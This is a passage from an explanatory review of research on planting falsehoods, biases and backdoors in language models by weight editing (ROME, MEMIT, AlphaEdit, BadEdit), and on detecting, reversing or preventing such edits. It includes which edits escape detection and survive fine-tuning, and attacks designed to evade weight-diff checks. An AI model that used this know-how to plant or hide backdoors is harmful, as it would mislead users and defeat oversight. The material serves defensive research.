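A planted fact that the model can state but seldom use may be enough for an attacker who wants it to repeat a slogan, but it is much less valuable to one who wants to corrupt the model's analysis or advice.

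### Are the edits stealthy?

Chen and colleagues measured stealth by whether an edit changes a model's scores on general tests. For Llama 3 8B, the average scores after one ROME edit were:

| Accuracy (%) | Before editing | After planting a falsehood | After planting a bias | After correcting an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 62.40 | 61.12 | 61.96 | 59.92 |
| NaturalQuestions (general knowledge) | 35.81 | 35.24 | 35.88 | 35.88 |
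| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.60 | 99.56 | 99.56 | 99.44 |
| NLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 85.00 | 84.96 | 85.36 | 84.80 |

The changes are tiny and look the same for malicious and helpful edits. But two of the four tests are poor evidence. On BoolQ, the unedited model scored only about 12 points above random guessing, so its score had little room to fall. The GSM8K baseline is hard to believe. Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *Meta Llama 3 8B*, lists a score of 79.6% when the prompt includes eight worked examples and the model can reason step by step. Chen and colleagues told the model to give a number with no working, which should make the test harder, yet it scored 99.6%.

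The same thing happens with Llama 2 7B in EditRisk-Bench, where the baseline is 92.3%, while Microsoft lists 25.7%. Both teams probably scored the answers incorrectly, and neither explains its scoring for this test. Even if the number were right, a test on which a model gets nearly everything right before and after an edit is not sensitive to the edit's effects.

EditRisk-Bench also reports little change on general tests, but its figures for biased edits to Llama 3 8B match those of Chen and colleagues to the last digit, including the standard deviations, so they don't appear to be independent confirmation. The table compares these figures with a different NaturalQuestions baseline (33.0%), which makes planting a bias appear to improve the model's general knowledge. The figures for falsehoods and unsafe edits do differ from Chen and colleagues' and mostly show similarly small changes. The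 exception is fine-tuning to plant a falsehood, after which the NaturalQuestions score rose from 33.0% to 38.0%.

Mao and colleagues also measured locality, the share of unrelated answers that an edit leaves unchanged. ROME's locality was 41.7% on Llama 3 8B, 50.3% on Mistral 7B and 41.5% on Qwen2.5 7B, so on Llama its edits changed more than half of the unrelated answers.

Both results can be true, mainly because the tests cover different things. Hardly any NaturalQuestions questions will be close to the edited subject, where most of the damage occurs. Meng and colleagues noted the same weakness in zsRE. The locality questions are probably much closer to the edit, since Mao and colleagues took their single-step falsehoods from RippleEdits, a dataset made for studying how an edit affects surrounding facts.

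The two measures also differ because accuracy counts right answers and locality counts unchanged ones. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions right, and an edit turns 50 right answers wrong, 50 wrong answers right, and 100 wrong answers into different wrong answers. Accuracy is still 40%, but locality is 80%.

High locality alone isn't very useful, either. Knowledge Neurons, an older locate-and-edit method, had 95.8% locality on Llama 3 8B, but its edits didn't work: edit success went from 22.0% to 21.1%. WISE, which keeps new facts in a separate memory, had 100% edit success and 100% locality.

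The evidence that the edits are stealthy therefore covers only standard benchmarks, and BadEdit's tiny losses on CoQA have the same limit. Detailed questions about the edited subject would reveal more, but a tester has to know which subject to ask about.

### Can one edit ruin a model?

Youssef and colleagues considered the objection that editing damages a model too much for anyone to want it. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, found that a single ROME edit can do exactly that. They applied the edits in CounterFact one at a time, each to a fresh copy of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J or Llama 2 7B. Running full benchmarks on every copy would have taken far too long, so they measured perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences instead:

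perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 50 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 50 equally likely tokens. The unedited models scored between 37 and 68, and Yang and colleagues treated anything over 1,000 as a collapse.

At most 0.4% of the 21,919 edits caused any one model to collapse: 77 for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama 2 7B. The worst edit to GPT-J raised its perplexity from 50 to 184,391. The model's accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 61.4% to zero, and its accuracy on a two-choice test of physical common sense fell from 75.4% to 51.9%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

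Locality does not reliably show whether an edit has damaged a model's general abilities. After an edit about who makes the software Motion, GPT-2 XL had perfect locality but a perplexity of 6,275. After an edit that changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, it had a locality of zero but was otherwise as capable as before.

For GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject of nearly every fatal edit was a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft". For Llama 2, the subjects were names ending in a full stop, such as "Joe Garagiola Sr." The first group matters in practice because an attacker could easily want to edit a fact about a country or a well-known product.

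The cause was a flaw in ROME's code, not in its mathematics. The formula uses the averaged key, k*, throughout. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the same group explains that the code used k* in some places and kᵘ, the key for the subject with no text before it, in others. The denominator was (C⁻¹k*)ᵀkᵘ when it should have been (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*.

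The two keys are usually similar, so the mistake does no harm. But suppose C is the identity matrix, k* = (1,0) and kᵘ = (0.01,1). The correct denominator is 1, but the code uses 0.01, so the change to W is a hundred times too large. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for edits that caused a collapse.

The keys differ this much when the subject is the first token of the text. No earlier tokens can then influence its representation, which in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J is very different from that of the same word later in a sentence. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral put a special token at the start of every text, so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, these models collapsed as well. They did not find out why edits to names ending in a full stop break Llama 2, but the same edits did no serious damage to Llama 3 8B or the other models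 they tried.

Using the averaged key everywhere prevents the collapse. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found the same flaw independently and released a corrected version, r-ROME. In 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, r-ROME planted the new fact almost as often as ROME (99.7% versus 99.9%) and did less damage to neighbouring facts.

Yang and colleagues' correction prevents the model from collapsing, but the edit doesn't always work. On the edits that had made GPT-2 XL collapse, edit success was only 5.2%, because the test question still began with the subject and so produced the unusual key. Putting random text before the question raised edit success to 100%. An attacker can't make users add this text, but many products put instructions before the user's question anyway.

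### Damage from many edits

Editing at scale still does harm after the code is fixed. When Gupta and colleagues made the same 5,000 edits to GPT-J one after another, the original ROME finished with an edit success of 62.4% and r-ROME, the fixed version, with 97.9%. But r-ROME scored only 59.5% on neighbouring facts, where guessing would get 50%, compared with 80.6% when each edit was made to a fresh model. They write that r-ROME allows large-scale editing "without loss of performance", but concede in their limitations that general abilities still decline as edits accumulate.

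An attack may need only a handful of edits, and at that scale the damage depends mostly on the method and the choice of facts. Yang and colleagues made 107 successive edits to Llama 2 7B, using ordinary facts that had not caused a collapse. With ROME, perplexity rose from 37.3 to 37.5 and accuracy on NaturalQuestions fell from 18.6% to 17.3%. MEMIT raised perplexity to 99.8 and cut accuracy to 1.2%, while fine-tuning and MEND left the model performing close to chance on most tests. With the 107 facts that had caused collapses, all four methods severely damaged the model. Yang and colleagues proposed the perplexity check to help editors catch such failures, but an attacker could also use it to discard a broken model before publishing.

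## Can malicious edits be detected, removed or prevented?

Defenders who have the original model can see every weight that an edit changed. With only the edited copy, they can still do a surprising amount, but how much depends on the attacker's editing method.

### With a trusted original

Anyone suspicious of PoisonGPT could have downloaded the real GPT-J and compared the two. Comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, would have shown that the files differed, and subtracting one set of weights from the other would have shown where. A single ROME edit changes only one weight matrix, and the change has rank one.

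In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) examined changes to a model's weights, looking for rows that changed far more than the others and for a change concentrated in a single rank-one component. A backdoor edited into GPT-2 in the style of ROME and BadEdit showed both signs. Tanveer also planted a backdoor in the 2.8-billion-parameter Phi-2 by changing about 0.0002% of its weights. The model's predictions on eight ordinary prompts hardly changed, but the change in the most-altered row was 226 standard deviations above the average.

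The comparison is less useful when the publisher claims to have improved the model, because the weights should differ anyway. Tanveer's check also flagged a harmlessly fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model, whose largest outlier was 14 standard deviations, compared with 20 for a version containing an edited backdoor. A person could have told these two models apart, because the harmless training had changed 196 matrices and the edit only three. But if an attacker fine-tuned a model and then added a few edits, the comparison would show both kinds of change mixed together.

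### With a list of suspect facts

Without the original model, a defender can still check whether a particular fact looks edited. Researchers have trained classifiers to do this using the suspect model's hidden states (its internal vectors) or output probabilities. One, DEED, detects whether a given fact has changed, and another, KETI, sorts edits into types such as misinformation and bias.

Both need someone to supply the facts to check, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls "highly impractical". That seems right for a general inspection, though a newsroom worried about one election could probably write a useful list of facts.

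A classifier may also miss edits made with a method absent from its training data, since different methods leave different traces. ROME tends to make the planted answer abnormally probable. AlphaEdit, a newer locate-and-edit method that confines its changes to directions the existing keys barely use, shows this effect much less.

### With only the edited weights

Some edits leave a detectable pattern in the weight matrix they change. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, Youssef and colleagues found that over 80% of the rows in a ROME update point in the same direction, which makes the edited matrix's rows more alike. For one group of edits to GPT-2 XL, the average similarity between rows rose more than 175-fold. In Llama 3, the update's rows split about evenly between two opposite directions, so this increase in similarity does not appear.

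EditScope is a detection method designed to recover the planted answer from a model's edited weights. To train it, researchers made hundreds of separate edits to a model and kept the edited matrix from each. They then swapped the matrices into the model one at a time, gave it the same meaningless input of five new tokens, and trained the other weights in that layer so that the model would output each matrix's planted answer. Since the input never changes, the model can get the answer only from the matrix. After training on 600 matrices, EditScope recovered the planted answer for at least 91% of new ROME edits on each of the four models tested.

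EditScope outputs only the answer, such as "Paris", and not the subject. A separate classifier correctly identified which of 30 relations an edit had changed (a person's mother tongue, for instance) 64.9% of the time on GPT-2 XL and 26.6% on Llama 3, where chance is about 3.6%. EditScope would also output an answer for a clean model, so its output alone can't show that a model was edited. Its training matrices came from edits to the clean model. A defender without that model would have to make the training edits on top of the attacker's, and these could be harder to separate.

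To remove an edit, Youssef and colleagues use the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one components in order of size:

W' = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ

Here W' is the edited matrix, each σ is the size of a component, and the vectors u and v give its directions. The repair drops the k largest components and keeps the rest:

W̃ = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, summed over i > k

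Dropping the largest component of an edited matrix removes the edit if the edit is larger than the original components. Suppose the original matrix has components of sizes 3, 2 and 1, and an edit adds one of size 10 at right angles to them all. Dropping the largest component restores the original exactly. If the edit had size 0.5, dropping the largest component would destroy ordinary knowledge and leave the edit in place. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component almost matches the ROME update (a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction). In Llama 3, the similarity is only 0.20, and the edit is spread over several of the largest components.

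The table gives results for ROME. The last two columns use the best k for each model, between 11 and 15, and compare only the next token.

| ROME edits (%) | EditScope names planted answer | Same, for unseen relations | Original answer restored | Planted answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.40 | 99.70 | 94.52 | 1.29 |
| GPT-J | 97.60 | 94.42 | 80.00 | 2.26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.47 | 91.21 | 80.00 | 6.45 |
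| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.20 | 87.45 | 62.90 | 26.13 |

The repair removes planted answers more reliably than it restores the original ones. On Qwen2.5, it left more than a quarter of the planted answers in place. Finding the best k also required the original answers, which a real defender would not have. The choice of k matters little for GPT-2 XL, where every value from 3 to 15 restored at least 90% of answers, but on Llama 3 the rate varied from 45% to 80% over the same range. Removing 15 components from Llama 3 did not lower its scores on six standard tests, although such tests also miss most of the damage that edits do.

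The same operation gives a rough test for whether someone has tampered with a model. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 components and counted how many different continuations the model gave for the same passage. Edited GPT-J gave an average of 2.46, compared with 1.37 for the clean model. The gap was narrower for Llama 3, at 1.84 and 1.36. These averages don't show how often the test would misjudge a single model.

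Results for other editing methods varied widely. EditScope identified the planted answer for over 99% of MEND edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For MEMIT edits, the rate was 91% on Qwen2.5 but only 66% on Mistral 7B, and for AlphaEdit it was less than 3%. Undoing AlphaEdit's changes to Llama 3 required dropping 2,162 of the 4,096 components in each matrix, and even that restored only 64% of the model's original answers.

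### Undoing some edits and keeping others

Dropping whole components removes good edits along with bad ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to undo only chosen edits. They scale every entry of the vectors in the largest components by a factor between 0 and 1. They train these factors until the model's answers about the chosen facts match the answers of a copy without these components. A penalty discourages changes anywhere except at the end of the subject's name, where locate-and-edit methods insert facts.

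They compared this with using editing as the defence, by having AlphaEdit write the old answers back. In the main test they made 100 edits and undid 50. The table shows how often the next token matched the original model's for the edits they undid, and how often it matched the edited model's for those they meant to keep.

| Matching next tokens (%), ROME edits | Undone facts: dials | Undone facts: re-editing | Kept edits: dials | Kept edits: re-editing |
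|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-2 XL | 96 | 85 | 74 | 85 |
| CounterFact, Llama 3 8B | 76 | 76 | 84 | 91 |
| zsRE, GPT-2 XL | 97 | 99 | 77 | 47 |
| zsRE, Llama 3 8B | 73 | 61 | 87 | 86 |

Neither approach is better overall. Re-editing kept more of the other edits on CounterFact, while the dials did far better on zsRE with GPT-2 XL. Both did poorly on MEMIT edits to Llama 3. On zsRE, the dials restored 47% of the chosen facts and kept 49% of the other edits.

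Both approaches also assume that the defender already knows which facts to undo. Jiang and colleagues left that to the detection methods and did not test what happens when detection is wrong.

### Does fine-tuning remove edits?

Companies often fine-tune a downloaded model for their own purposes, which might remove an edit that nobody knew about. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested this with 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. LoRA, a cheaper method, freezes them and trains small low-rank additions. These are some of the results for 1,000 zsRE edits, after fine-tuning on unrelated commonsense questions:

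| Edit success (%) | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 77.85 | 43.51 | 81.22 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.10 | 84.53 | 98.74 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 93.13 | 54.52 | 24.74 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99.31 | 84.74 | 98.98 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 7B | 93.23 | 50.45 | 24.36 |

Fine-tuning with LoRA weakened the edits in every test but never came close to removing them all. Full fine-tuning removed most of AlphaEdit's edits from two models but had little effect on its edits to GPT-J. It lowered the success rate of 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J somewhat more, from 96.63% to 89.38%. A company that fine-tunes a suspect model therefore can't assume that any malicious edits are gone.

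BadEdit's backdoors mostly survived further training, but they may not be an exception. BadEdit uses a MEMIT-style update, and its persistence tests used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the same two models in which ordinary MEMIT edits survived full fine-tuning. It is also easier for a backdoor to tip the choice between two labels than for a zsRE edit to produce an exact answer.

Edited facts seem more fragile than facts a model learned in training. Wen and Zhang (2025) compared the two, mostly in GPT-2 XL, in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. The edited model recalled about 80% of a set of ordinary facts both before and after fine-tuning, while its recall of edited facts generally fell further.

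The two studies differ on which layers a defender should train. Wen and Zhang found that fine-tuning erased the most edits when it concentrated on the layers around the edit, and erased fewer when those layers were frozen. Cheng and colleagues report that training only the edited layers, or only the other layers, removes more edits than training every layer.

Their evidence for this seems to include a figure from the wrong model. For 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, they report an edit success of 57.80% after training the edited layers and 90.55% after training all layers. But in their main results for the same model and number of edits, the second figure is between 48.60% and 56.90%, depending on the type of fine-tuning. Those results list 90.55% for GPT-2 XL.

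### Finding and removing backdoors

A backdoor is harder to look for because the defender doesn't know the trigger. Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, can work without the trigger or the original model. It inserts rare and special tokens into chat-like prompts and checks whether the model responds with an action, such as a request to open a program. The scanner labels a model "backdoored" only if it finds clear evidence of this kind, and "suspicious" if it finds weaker anomalies.

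Tanveer ran the scanner on five altered models and 17 clean ones. It labelled four of the altered models "backdoored", and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". It labelled none "clean". In this sample, a "backdoored" label was therefore always right, but a "suspicious" label was almost useless for telling altered models from clean ones. Tanveer had also refined the scanner's rules on the same models, so new ones would be a harder test.

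The scanner is poorly suited to many editing attacks. It rated the BadEdit-style GPT-2 model only "suspicious" because the planted output was not an action. A search through rare tokens would also probably miss a backdoor triggered by a subject such as chemistry.

Rounding a model's weights, which many people do to save memory, may disable some backdoors. Three of Tanveer's altered models produced their exact planted output before Tanveer rounded the weights to 8-bit precision, and none did afterward. These backdoors came from a gradient-based method, not from ROME or MEMIT, and an attacker could design one to survive rounding.

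Editing can also be used to repair models. Researchers have used it to remove private data and, with a method called DINM, to make answers less toxic. *BackFlush*, by Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), applies a related idea to backdoors. It teaches the model harmless new material and then makes the model unlearn it, partly by rotating its embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens). This apparently removes the backdoor too. Rachapudi and colleagues report that attacks then succeed about 1% of the time and that accuracy on clean inputs is about 99%.

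The paper lists edited backdoors among the threats, but reports testing the method on backdoors planted by fine-tuning. The detection step also needs a clean model. It relies on the observation that a model with one backdoor learns a second more easily, and measures this by comparing the model's loss with the clean model's.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Of these defences, only Tanveer's comparison with a trusted original appears to have been tested against attacks designed to evade it. Some attacks kept every row's change below the alarm threshold, others spread the change over many rows, and others penalised concentration in one component. None of the nine completed runs planted the exact target output. That is encouraging, but each run stopped after 2,000 or 5,000 steps, and Tanveer cautions that the result does not prove the check robust.

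An attacker needs little knowledge of EditScope to evade it, because AlphaEdit already does so without having been designed to. However, fine-tuning generally erased AlphaEdit's changes more easily than MEMIT's, so an edit that is harder to detect may also be less likely to last.

### Preventing tampering

Existing tools such as Sigstore let a publisher sign a model file cryptographically, so that anyone can check who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. This helps against a lookalike such as PoisonGPT only if the original developer signs its models and users check for the signature. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compares models' metadata, how they split text, and fingerprints of their weights to work out which model another one descends from. As Tanveer points out, knowing where a model came from doesn't establish how it behaves. An attacker can, for instance, sign a doctored model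 under their own name.

A verified record of changes would address this more directly. In their position paper, Youssef and colleagues argue that someone should check whether an "improved" model really results from the data, training procedure and settings that its publisher describes. Mithril Security's AICert was meant to supply such records, but in 2023 people could only join a waiting list for it. Repeating the training to check a publisher's account would cost about as much as the original training, so a practical scheme would have to record the process as it happens.

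Models that resist unauthorised edits are still a research goal, and the position paper calls for work on them. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can change them, so in a resistant model, edits would have to either fail to produce the intended change or damage the model so badly that nobody would want to use it.
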